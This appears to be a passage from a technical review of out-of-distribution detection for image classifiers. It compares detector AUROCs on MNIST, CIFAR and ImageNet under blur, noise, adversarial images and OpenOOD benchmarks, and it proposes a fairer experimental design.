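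*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distribution. Even under this definition, non-overlap between normal and OOD images is not enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection does become learnable if every normal image is more than some known distance τ from every OOD image. A detector can then accept any image within τ of a training image and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD image, and its false alarms become rarer as training images fill the normal region.

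This resembles nearest-neighbour detection, and it shows another way that varied images make detection harder. If the normal region is 10τ wide in each of k directions, it contains about 10ᵏ cells of width τ. Covering every cell takes at least 100 training images when k = 2 and ten billion when k = 10. A training set of fixed size therefore leaves larger gaps when normal images vary in more independent ways.

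The gap assumption does not fit slight blur well. Blur can be arbitrarily weak, and ordinary photo collections contain slightly out-of-focus pictures, so a blurred copy of one photograph may be as sharp as another photograph in the training set.

#### Why a perfect density model is not enough

A perfect estimate of p(x) might seem to settle which images are abnormal. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that it does not, because density depends on how a file or network represents the image. If a reversible function f recodes each image x, the density becomes

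p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x.

If a pixel's brightness is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, its probability density is 1 throughout that range. If the square of the brightness is stored instead, 0.1 becomes 0.01, with a density of 5, and 0.9 becomes 0.81, with a density of 0.56. Judged by density, the dark pixel now seems nine times as normal as the bright one, although squaring neither added nor removed information.

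Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable recoding can produce almost any ranking of images by density. They also prove that in two or more dimensions, a recoding can swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen outlier without changing the overall distribution. So even if features followed a Gaussian exactly, the images with the lowest density might not be the outliers. Typicality tests have the same weakness because they use the same densities.

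The recodings in these proofs are artificial, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that engineers rarely choose features to defeat a detector. Reversible linear recodings don't change the Mahalanobis distance, because the covariance matrix changes along with the features. But each layer of a network is a different nonlinear representation, and the normal images alone are not enough to determine which layer ranks images as a person would.

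One remedy is to compare two densities:

s(x) = log p(x) − log p(normal)(x)

Recoding stretches both densities by the same factor, so the score stays the same. The relative Mahalanobis distance has this form, with one Gaussian for all training images as the background. A score of this form requires an explicit assumption about what abnormal images look like. For a known blur, a developer can blur normal images and use the distribution of the blurred images as the background. If blur only shifts a Gaussian by Δ, the score reduces to a constant plus Δᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_c). This is the same direction-aware detector whose separation did not fall as the number of features grew.

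## The same detectors tested on digits and on photographs

If detection is easier when normal images vary less, detectors should do better on MNIST digits than on CIFAR-10 photographs, because the digits are much more alike. Direct comparisons have given mixed results. Most of them date from 2016 to 2018 and used the small networks of the time. They tested adversarial images and images from other datasets far more often than blurred ones.

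### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In the oldest comparison, Hendrycks and Gimpel used softmax confidence to detect OOD images and, contrary to expectation, got a higher AUROC with their CIFAR-10 network (0.96) than with their digit network (0.91). But the OOD images differed. The digit network received letters, characters from many alphabets, grey photographs and two kinds of random noise, while the CIFAR-10 network received photographs of scenes and one kind of noise.

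Only Gaussian noise appeared in both tests, with an AUROC of 0.90 for digits and 0.97 for photographs. That gap is hard to interpret, because switching from Gaussian to uniform noise made a larger difference, raising the AUROC to 0.99 on the same digit network.

When Hendrycks and Gimpel used softmax confidence to detect misclassified inputs instead, performance fell as the datasets became more complex, as expected. The AUROC was 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100.

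Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, found that adversarial images were clearly easier to detect for digits than for photographs. They made these images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that pushes the network towards a wrong label. Their simplest detector, taken from earlier work, estimates how densely the features of the predicted class's training images surround those of the new image. Its AUROC was 0.975 on MNIST digits and 0.827 on CIFAR-10 photographs.

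Their own detector also asks whether another class would fit the activations better. Suppose an attacker alters a 3 so that the network labels it 8. The softmax probabilities might be 0.95 for 8 and 0.05 for 3, while the densities of the activations favour 3 by 0.7 to 0.3. The detector measures the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p log(p / q)

where p comes from the densities and q from softmax. Here D is 0.3 log(0.3 / 0.95) + 0.7 log(0.7 / 0.05) ≈ 1.5. It would be 0 if the two agreed. The full version compares all classes, gives more weight to pairs of classes that the network rarely confuses, and takes the highest result from several layers. It narrowed the gap to 0.989 on MNIST against 0.924 on CIFAR-10.

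Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, found almost no difference in detection between the datasets. Their detector follows an image through the network in four steps.

1. In each layer, find the five normal images with the closest activations and use their labels to predict the new image's class.
2. Note each layer at which the predicted class changes.
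3. Use normal images to estimate the probability pᵢ of a change at layer i.
4. Add log pᵢ for each layer with a change and log(1 − pᵢ) for each layer without one. A low total is suspicious.

A change at an early layer where pᵢ is 0.3 lowers the total by 1.2, while one at a late layer where pᵢ is 0.01 lowers it by 4.6. Adversarial images tend to produce late changes because they start close to their true class and have to end up in the attacker's class.

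Katzir and Elovici used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that produces a chosen wrong label. The AUROC was 0.91 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10. Their abstract gives 0.95 for CIFAR-10, but that figure excludes photographs the network had misclassified before the attack. They give no matching figure for MNIST, so the fair comparison is between 0.91 and 0.92.

| Experiment | Networks (MNIST; CIFAR-10) | Images to detect | Detector | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
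|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | 3 fully connected layers; wide ResNet | several OOD collections, different for each dataset | softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | same | Gaussian noise | softmax confidence | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | same | unaltered images with wrong labels | softmax confidence | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Miller and colleagues | LeNet-5; 16-layer convolutional network | FGSM | density for the predicted class | 0.975 | 0.827 |
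| Miller and colleagues | same | FGSM | densities compared with softmax, several layers | 0.989 | 0.924 |
| Katzir and Elovici | 6-layer convolutional network; VGG-16 | Carlini–Wagner | class changes between layers | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because similar networks can give different results. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a similar digit network for a second experiment, and its softmax AUROC on the same OOD collections differed from the first network's by up to 0.03.

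Searching for neighbours in every layer is slow, so other researchers group each layer's activations into clusters. They treat an image as OOD if the clusters it falls into have no class in common across the layers. Their average scores for normal and OOD images are further apart on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. This doesn't establish a difference in AUROC, because averages don't show how much the two groups overlap. *Identification of untrained class data using neuron clusters* (Lee and Chae, 2023) groups units instead of images, according to the type of input that activates them. With a ResNet, this method distinguished trained from untrained classes with an accuracy of at least 85% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of photographs.

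### Newer tests

*NCCR* (2025), the closest recent replication, also uses adversarial images. One of its attacks, JSMA, changes only a few pixels, but drastically. In one of the paper's two test settings, the six AUROCs for this attack range from 0.912 to 1.000 on MNIST and from 0.905 to 0.997 on CIFAR-10. The ranges are almost the same, and the high scores on MNIST leave little room for one detector to beat another.

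Recent tests with ordinary perturbations are harder to compare between digits and photographs. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) altered 2,000 MNIST test digits by moving them three pixels to the right, adding noise or covering a square in the middle. In one case, an uncertainty score separated altered from unaltered digits with an AUROC of 0.934, even though the classifier often misclassified the altered ones. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) tested 20 detectors on perturbed CIFAR-100 photographs. With a ResNet-18, softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.786 under blur, 0.710 under noise and 0.832 under simulated weather.

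The 0.934 is for detecting altered images and the 0.786 is for detecting misclassified images, so the gap between them is not evidence that detection is easier on digits. The perturbations also differ, and CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as MNIST.

### Making the digits noisier

Miller and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by making the digits less uniform. They added Gaussian noise to the training digits, retrained the classifier, refitted the detectors, and tested whether the detectors could tell new adversarial digits from noisy normal ones.

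| Detector | Original digits | Noisy digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| density for the predicted class | 0.975 | 0.875 | 0.827 |
| densities compared with softmax, several layers | 0.989 | 0.955 | 0.924 |

For the simpler detector, noise removed about two-thirds of the advantage that digits had over photographs, as the theory of spread predicts. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 97.2%, so lower accuracy can't explain much of the lost advantage.

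But Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same mean and variance as the attack's changes, so the detector had to tell one small pixel change from another of the same size. Variation in pose or background might have mattered less. They left the CIFAR-10 photographs unchanged because they considered such images "intrinsically 'noisy'".

Clean digits also allow detection methods that would make no sense for photographs. A normal MNIST digit is usually a single connected white shape, while JSMA leaves stray white pixels around it. Miller and colleagues detected JSMA with an AUROC of 0.97 by counting the separate white regions, which was better than several of their activation-based detectors. On CIFAR-10, none of the detectors they compared detected JSMA easily.

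### Learning from blurred digits

Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a detector on perturbed digits. They added a decoder to their classifier to reconstruct the image from the network's activations. They then froze both parts and trained a small additional network to tell normal digits from blurred, rotated or noisy ones. This network's inputs included the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction.

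The detector's average AUROC across five OOD collections was 1.00 after rounding, compared with 0.93 for softmax confidence. This shows that training on examples of blur, rotation and noise can help a detector to recognise other unusual images. The experiment didn't test how well the detector finds blur, because none of the five collections contained blurred digits. One collection was pure Gaussian noise, which is close to some of the detector's training examples.

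They didn't repeat this experiment on CIFAR-10, where the method might not work as well. *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (Gorbett and Blanchard, 2020) reports that Outlier Exposure, a related method for photographs, did poorly when its examples of unusual images were noisy copies of normal ones. Outlier Exposure's developers used real photographs of other things instead.

### Uniform and varied photographs

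Comparing sets of photographs with each other removes some of the differences between digits and photographs. In *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification*, Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on each of three datasets: one of birds, one of cars, and Caltech-101, which has 101 varied categories. They then used each dataset in turn as the normal data.

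| Normal images | OOD images | Softmax confidence | Energy | Activation ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | birds | 0.872 | 0.830 | 0.468 |
| Caltech-101 | cars | 0.853 | 0.840 | 0.701 |
| birds | Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.940 | 0.721 |
| birds | cars | 0.988 | 0.971 | 0.885 |
| cars | Caltech-101 | 0.967 | 0.989 | 0.455 |
| cars | birds | 0.976 | 0.996 | 0.518 |

The detection figures are AUROC scores. For softmax confidence and energy, detection was always better when the normal images were all of one kind. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that varied images occupy a broader region of the feature space, which is harder to draw a boundary around. The bird network was less accurate than the Caltech-101 network (83.6% against 86.8%), so classifier accuracy doesn't explain the result.

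But Caltech-101 includes birds and cars, so some of the "unusual" images in the first two rows show familiar things, which would lower the AUROC regardless of the spread. The detector in the last column, which counts how many units stay within their training range, doesn't follow the pattern, since it did worst with the uniform set of cars.

Gorbett and Blanchard tested detection on increasingly varied photographs and found no steady decline. They trained a linear classifier on the network's features and softmax outputs to separate normal images the network classified correctly from perturbed ones it misclassified. The classifier's AUROC was 0.982 for CIFAR-10, 0.994 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and 1.000 for ImageNet. Softmax confidence alone gave 0.945, 0.895 and 0.927. Evidently, detection can work well on varied images when the detector can learn from examples of the same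 perturbations.

### Raising the strength step by step

Checking whether a detector's score responds sensibly to blur requires testing more than one strength of blur. Xu-Darme and colleagues raised the strength in steps and recorded each detector's average confidence, where higher means more normal. They summarised the trend with Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if confidence falls at every step and 1 if it rises at every step. A useful detector should have a correlation near −1.

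| Confidence measure | Caltech-101, ResNet-50 | Birds, ResNet-50 | Cars, ResNet-50 | Birds, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | −1.00 | −0.90 | −1.00 | −0.86 |
| Energy | −0.85 | 0.61 | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| Activation ranges | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Patterns shared by all classes | −0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Patterns for each class | −0.95 | 1.00 | −0.86 | −0.96 |

The activation-range method rated images as more normal as they became blurrier, on every dataset and in both networks. The other measures, apart from softmax confidence, did the same in at least one case.

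#### How blur can look normal

Blur tends to shrink activations, which can bring units back inside their training range. Suppose three units have training ranges of 0 to 4, 0 to 6 and 0 to 5, and a sharp but slightly unusual photograph gives 4.4, 3 and 5.2, so the first and third units are out of range. If blur reduces every activation by a fifth, the values become 3.5, 2.4 and 4.2, all within range. In most image networks the lower limit is 0, so shrinking an activation can't take it below the range.

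Noise had the opposite effect, with a correlation of −1.00 in every case, because it pushed more units beyond their upper limits. Henzinger and colleagues' boxes use similar limits, so they could have the same weakness. Separate boxes for small clusters might avoid it, since some of their lower limits will be above 0.

Energy can also fail when blur makes a second species look plausible. Suppose a sharp photo of a bird has logits of 10, 0 and 0, which give a softmax confidence of almost 1 and an energy of −10.0. If blur changes the logits to 9.8, 9.6 and 0, the softmax confidence drops to 0.55, but the energy also falls, to −10.4, which counts as more normal. This would produce the pattern in the bird column, where softmax confidence fell as blur increased and energy-based confidence tended to rise.

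The last two rows of the table belong to Xu-Darme and colleagues' own method. It learns filters that respond to recurring parts of an image, such as a wheel, and finds the strongest match H anywhere in the new image. With a typical match μ and a scale s, the confidence is

C = 1 / (1 + exp(−(H − μ) / s))

A weak match lowers the confidence C, but an abnormally strong match only moves C closer to 1. If blur strengthens the match, confidence rises. On the same bird photographs, confidence rose with blur in ResNet-50 and fell in VGG-19, so the photographs alone can't be the cause.

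#### A mild test of blur

These correlations don't measure how large the changes were. A confidence that rose from 0.900 to 0.901 in tiny steps would still get a correlation of 1.

The blur was also much weaker than its σ values would normally produce. Xu-Darme and colleagues raised σ to 10 pixels but averaged each pixel only with its eight direct neighbours. The central pixel's weight was 13% at σ = 2 and 11% at σ = 10, close to the minimum of one-ninth. At any σ, such a filter blurs no more than an ordinary Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.8 pixels, which is less than 0.2% of the width of their bird and car photographs. The experiment shows that some scores respond to slight blur in the wrong direction, but they might behave differently under heavy blur.

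#### Different blurs, opposite directions

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) used stronger perturbations. It tested Glow, the generative model that gave high densities to house numbers, on CIFAR-10 photographs at five levels of severity. These are AUROCs for two of the anomaly scores computed from the model:

| Score | Blur | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
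|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | Gaussian | 0.554 | 0.711 | 0.855 |
| first | motion | 0.592 | 0.661 | 0.689 |
| first | glass | 0.148 | 0.198 | 0.168 |
| second | Gaussian | 0.487 | 0.608 | 0.820 |
| second | motion | 0.470 | 0.534 | 0.575 |
| second | glass | 0.834 | 0.756 | 0.791 |

With the first score, Gaussian blur became easier to detect with each level, while glass blur looked more normal than the sharp photographs at every level. An AUROC of 0.15 means the score separated the images well but ranked them in the wrong order. Reversing the score would give 0.85 for glass blur but ruin detection of the others. The two blurs probably differ because Gaussian blur smooths an image, while glass blur shuffles nearby pixels, which adds fine irregularities. The second score detected glass blur well but was close to chance for mild Gaussian blur and most motion blur.

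#### Thresholds and exceptions

A perturbation may need a certain strength before it noticeably changes activations. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) compared hidden-layer activations for 793 real photographs and their blurred copies. On one of its measures, mild blur made no significant difference (p = 0.61), but medium blur did (p = 0.0005). Medium blur made the activations of real photographs resemble those of computer-generated ones, so a detector of fake images could wrongly flag blurred real photographs.

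Miller and colleagues varied the strength of their attacks. On MNIST, their best detector's AUROC was above 0.98 once JSMA changed at least 5% of the pixels on average. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was only 0.711 for the weakest Carlini–Wagner attack, but that attack fooled the classifier in just 31% of attempts. Stronger attacks succeeded more often and were easier to detect. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, changing the step size had no clear effect on detection.

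Perturbations can also interfere with the detection of new classes. *ICONIC-444* (2026) added five levels of noise to sharp photographs from an almond-sorting task and tested how well detectors using a ResNet-18 still recognised OOD images. Detection generally worsened as the noise increased, but the nearest-neighbour detector improved at the two highest levels for OOD images that were very different from almonds.

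### When the network hardly reacts

How well a detector works can depend heavily on the classifier. EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector recognised adversarial images in a standard classifier but not in one trained to resist them. A second method, which estimates how replacing parts of the activations would affect the output, did slightly better than chance on the resistant classifier.

The resistant classifier probably reacts less to such images, and a detector that misses them may do little harm if the classifier still labels them correctly. But a researcher who compared a standard digit network with a resistant photograph network could easily mistake this effect for a difference between datasets. Success on MNIST against attackers who know about the detector has not carried over reliably to harder data.

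### What else differs between the tests

Katzir and Elovici used a 6-layer network with 1.2 million parameters for the MNIST digits and a 34-layer network with 15 million parameters for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Their detector gathers evidence at every layer, so it had far more evidence to use on the photographs. This may have hidden an advantage for digits.

The same two networks had accuracies of 99.1% on MNIST and 93.6% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, misclassified photographs made up 6.3% of the normal images but 30 to 40% of the false alarms. When Miller and colleagues left these photographs out, the AUROC of one version of their detector rose from 0.876 to 0.916. Misclassified photographs therefore explain part of the difficulty of CIFAR-10, though 0.916 is still below the MNIST results.

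Both studies used different attack settings for digits and photographs. Miller and colleagues used an FGSM step of 0.0005 on MNIST and 0.001 on CIFAR-10. Although the MNIST step was smaller, the altered digits had visible ghostly marks, while the altered photographs looked untouched. Katzir and Elovici ran their attack for 200 rounds on MNIST and for 1,000 on CIFAR-10, with stricter settings.

Using the same blur σ is a reasonable starting point for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are almost the same size, but not for images of very different sizes. Xu-Darme and colleagues applied the same filter to Caltech-101 images 224 pixels wide and bird photographs 448 pixels wide, so it blurred the bird photographs half as much relative to their size.

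Detectors tuned on one type of anomaly can do worse on another. Xu-Darme and colleagues included one detector that needs examples of OOD images to set the weight of each layer. With Caltech-101 as the normal set, it detected birds with an AUROC of 0.950 after tuning on birds, but only 0.286 after tuning on cars. When Gorbett and Blanchard left one type of problem image at a time out of their detector's training on CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.822 for FGSM images and from 0.998 to 0.952 for perturbed ones. These drops are larger than many of the differences between datasets.

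### An experiment that would separate the causes

A fairer test would use the same network design and training procedure for both datasets. MNIST digits can be padded to 32 by 32 pixels, and CIFAR-10 photographs can be converted to greyscale. Neither training set should include blurred images, and each network should be trained several times to show how much results vary by chance.

The digit network would still be more accurate. The experiment could correct for this by stopping that network's training early, when its accuracy matches the photograph network's, or by testing only images that each network labels correctly when they are sharp. These remedies have different side effects, so the experiment should report results for both.

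The researchers should test a range of blur strengths and match them between the datasets in more than one way. They could compare digits and photographs at the same σ, at the same loss of accuracy, and at the same loss of category information, the last with a measure like the one by Jiang and colleagues. An advantage for digits under all three would be convincing.

The researchers should train the detectors only on sharp images, and choose the layers and other settings before seeing any blurred ones. They should report how far blur moves the average score and how much the scores of sharp images vary, as well as AUROC, which depends on both.

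The last step is to vary the images within one dataset, as Miller and colleagues did by adding noise. Researchers could place digits at random positions, rotate them slightly or put them on photographic backgrounds, then retrain the network and refit the detectors each time. Unlike noise that imitates the attack, these variations would not resemble the blur the detectors are supposed to find.

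## What large benchmarks and field images show

OpenOOD tested dozens of detectors with shared code, so its results show whether a difference between datasets holds for most detectors or only a few. In the first version, by Yang and colleagues, MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet each served separately as the normal images. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues stopped using MNIST as normal images and trained each network three times instead of once, except on the full ImageNet.

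### From digits to ImageNet

These are the AUROCs for near-OOD images. Where there are two figures, the first comes from the 2022 version and the second from 2023.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.915 | 0.869 / 0.880 | 0.801 / 0.803 | 0.693 / 0.760 |
| Energy | 0.908 | 0.874 / 0.876 | 0.713 / 0.809 | 0.735 / 0.759 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.665 / 0.842 | 0.514 / 0.587 | 0.683 / 0.554 |
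| Nearest neighbour | 0.965 | 0.905 / 0.906 | 0.799 / 0.802 | 0.808 / 0.711 |
| Gram matrices | 0.739 | 0.586 / 0.587 | 0.554 / 0.517 | 0.683 / 0.617 |

And these are for far-OOD images:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.985 | 0.896 / 0.907 | 0.776 / 0.778 | 0.862 / 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.988 | 0.889 / 0.912 | 0.680 / 0.798 | 0.928 / 0.895 |
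| Mahalanobis | 0.981 | 0.888 / 0.897 | 0.701 / 0.694 | 0.940 / 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.967 | 0.928 / 0.930 | 0.822 / 0.824 | 0.980 / 0.902 |
| Gram matrices | 0.998 | 0.675 / 0.717 | 0.727 / 0.734 | 0.892 / 0.797 |

In the 2022 version, all five detectors were best at detecting near-OOD images on MNIST, worse on CIFAR-10 and worst on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis detector declined the most, from nearly perfect on MNIST to barely better than guessing on CIFAR-100.

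The decline doesn't continue on ImageNet. For far-OOD images, all five detectors did better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100 in both versions, although ImageNet has ten times as many classes. Yang and colleagues called this surprising. ImageNet photographs are much larger than CIFAR images. The tests also used different networks, with the small LeNet for MNIST, ResNet-18 for CIFAR and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

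The two ImageNet figures in each cell are not directly comparable because iNaturalist (wildlife photographs) and OpenImage-O (a varied collection) moved from the near-OOD group to the far-OOD group between versions. The nearest-neighbour detector's score therefore probably fell from 0.808 to 0.711 because the near-OOD images became harder.

Some figures also changed even though the OOD collections stayed the same. The Mahalanobis detector's near-OOD result rose from 0.665 to 0.842 on CIFAR-10, and the energy score's rose from 0.713 to 0.809 on CIFAR-100. The 2022 figures come from single runs, so even a difference of 0.1 between two of them could be due to details of training.

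ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, allows a closer comparison because Zhang and colleagues tested it against the same OOD collections as the full 1,000 classes. From 200 to 1,000 classes, near-OOD AUROC fell from 0.833 to 0.760 for softmax confidence, from 0.816 to 0.711 for nearest neighbour and from 0.619 to 0.554 for Mahalanobis. The 1,000-class network was larger, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely cause. But it was also less accurate (76.2% against 86.4%), which could explain part of the fall.

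The choice of detector can reverse which dataset appears harder. ASH, which removes many of a network's late activations and rescales the rest, did worse on CIFAR-10's small photographs than on ImageNet. It scored 0.753 for near-OOD images and 0.785 for far-OOD images on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.782 and 0.957 on ImageNet.

### New classes from the same collection

In the tests above, the OOD images usually came from a different collection, with its own colours, backgrounds and image processing. Yang and colleagues also ran tests that avoid this problem, in which they trained a network on some classes of a dataset and used the remaining classes as the OOD images.

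| Detector | MNIST, 6 known and 4 new | CIFAR-10, 6 and 4 | CIFAR-100, 50 and 50 | Tiny ImageNet, 20 and 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.962 | 0.853 | 0.810 | 0.730 |
| Energy | 0.981 | 0.849 | 0.827 | 0.756 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.429 | 0.551 | 0.576 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.975 | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.741 |
| Gram matrices | 0.823 | 0.610 | 0.575 | 0.637 |

Of the 13 detectors that need no special training, 11 did better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, with the same number of known and new classes in both datasets. This is the clearest benchmark evidence that new digits are easier to detect than new kinds of object, although the networks differed. The comparison doesn't show whether blur is also easier to detect in digits.

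On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.429, so it tended to score images of new classes as slightly more normal than images of known ones.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have raised the scores, but the gap between datasets remains. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared many of them on the version 1.5 benchmarks, including PSKD (2025), which trains a classifier partly on its own predictions. The paper's own method, AOE, builds on Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier to give every known class the same probability for extra photographs of things outside those classes.

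AOE replaces those equal probabilities with a softened version of the network's prediction. The network can then assign a photograph of a school bus a higher probability for "truck" than for "cat" while still having low confidence.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, ordinary training | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.833 / 0.901 |
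| PSKD | 0.917 / 0.946 | 0.815 / 0.824 | 0.828 / 0.914 |
| AOE | 0.956 / 0.970 | 0.883 / 0.860 | 0.856 / 0.892 |

For near-OOD images, the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is 0.077 with the plain softmax score and 0.073 with AOE.

On the full ImageNet, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested a detector that uses no OOD images and has no settings to tune. It computes the squared Mahalanobis distance d_c from the image's length-normalised features to each class mean and combines two summaries of these distances:

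s = log min_c d_c − log Var_c d_c

An image gets a low score if it lies close to one class and its distances to the other classes vary widely. The average AUROC was 0.891 across 11 ImageNet networks and 0.808 across six CIFAR-100 networks.

#### Large pretrained models

Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP and DINOv2, two models pretrained on far more images. CLIP learned to match photographs with text, and DINOv2 learned from unlabeled photographs. All three used vision transformers of the same size. CLIP was substantially better at detecting far-OOD images but had no clear advantage for near-OOD images. A simple classifier trained on DINOv2's features beat the ordinary classifier in every comparison.

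Even the largest DINOv2 model makes many errors on difficult images. Li and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes that are not in ImageNet-1K. They used softmax confidence as the detection score, with a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution photographs. The model wrongly accepted 56.2% of the out-of-distribution photographs, compared with 77.4% for ResNet-50.

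### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

Detection depends heavily on which dataset the network was trained on. In the 2026 comparison by Wan and colleagues, networks trained on CIFAR-10 detected CIFAR-100 images much better than networks trained on CIFAR-100 detected CIFAR-10 images. All the methods below train the network with real or artificial examples of unusual images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 images | CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-10 network, MNIST digits | CIFAR-100 network, MNIST digits |
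|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 0.866 | 0.791 | 0.916 | 0.823 |
| NPOS | 0.886 | 0.754 | 0.926 | 0.733 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.905 | 0.767 | 0.902 | 0.807 |
| MixOE | 0.875 | 0.782 | 0.917 | 0.761 |
| DOE | 0.926 | 0.755 | 0.852 | 0.725 |
| DAL | 0.919 | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.679 |
| AOE | 0.917 | 0.768 | 0.928 | 0.844 |

The first two columns use the same two image collections, so a simple distance between the collections can't explain the difference. Swapping their roles changes the network, its classes and the number of examples per class. Ordinary training gives about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77% on CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-100 network assigns lower confidence to its own normal images.

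More surprisingly, four of the seven methods in the last column had an AUROC of only about 0.73 to 0.81, even though people can easily tell a grey handwritten digit from a colour photograph. A second version of AOE did best, with 0.855. The figures vary between training runs (the standard deviation for Outlier Exposure was almost 0.06), but no method came close to perfect detection.

Images that a person would find very different from the training images can evidently produce activations that a detector accepts. The CIFAR-10 network trained with DAL detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.991, but handwritten digits from MNIST with only 0.754. One possible reason is that MNIST images are mostly black, and Müller and Hein found that plain images can produce short feature vectors that look normal.

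### When altered images count as normal

A standard benchmark asks detectors to separate new classes from ordinary test photographs. In the full-spectrum tests, Zhang and colleagues added altered images of known classes to the normal side, so a detector that flagged a blurred dog would lose points. For ImageNet, they drew the altered images from three sources:

- 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 perturbations, including blur, noise and simulated weather, at five strengths
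- ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects in other styles, such as drawings
- ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs of the same classes.

Most detectors' AUROC on near-OOD images fell by more than 0.10. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near-OOD images and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far-OOD images. MOS, a method that sorts the classes into broader groups, had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 0.729 to 0.662.

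These averages hide how badly the detectors treated the altered images. The normal side of the test contained 45,000 ordinary photographs and 50,000 altered images, because ImageNet-R has 30,000 images and ImageNet-V2 has 10,000. The AUROC is an average over normal images, so the figure for the altered ones alone is

(95 × 0.608 − 45 × 0.760) / 50 ≈ 0.47

Slightly more than half the time, therefore, softmax confidence was lower for an altered image of a known class than for an image of a new class.

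Whether this is a failure depends on the detector's purpose. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% in the mixed set, which by the same calculation implies about 35% accuracy on the altered images. A detector for new classes should accept all the altered images, but a detector for classification errors should flag the roughly two-thirds that are misclassified.

Training on more varied images helped somewhat. AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised accuracy on the mixed set to 57.5%. Combined with SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class, AugMix also raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.612 to 0.697, the best full-spectrum result. The far-OOD result did not change.

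The full-spectrum score provides little information about blur. Four of the 15 perturbations are blurs, so only about 2,700 of the 95,000 images are blurred. Drawings and other style changes are more than ten times as common.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot fix a basic problem with detectors based on features or logits, which is that neither kind measures whether an image came from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, and logit-based detectors measure whether the network is unsure which label to choose. Both can therefore miss out-of-distribution images and flag in-distribution ones.

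A network's features don't help detect a new class if the network never had to learn what sets that class apart. A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks correctly labelled 95% of test images from those classes, but using its features to detect dogs worked barely better than chance (AUROC 0.537).

Confidence is a poor detection score when the normal images are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so low confidence in any one label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the normal images, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was around 0.6. A ResNet-50 made the opposite error on pictures of striped textures, often labelling them with high confidence as a known object.

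They also measured how much choosing better features could reduce the Mahalanobis detector's error. They computed the principal directions of the normal and OOD features together and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks. In the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle, a classifier trained on both kinds of features, although the oracle still made errors.

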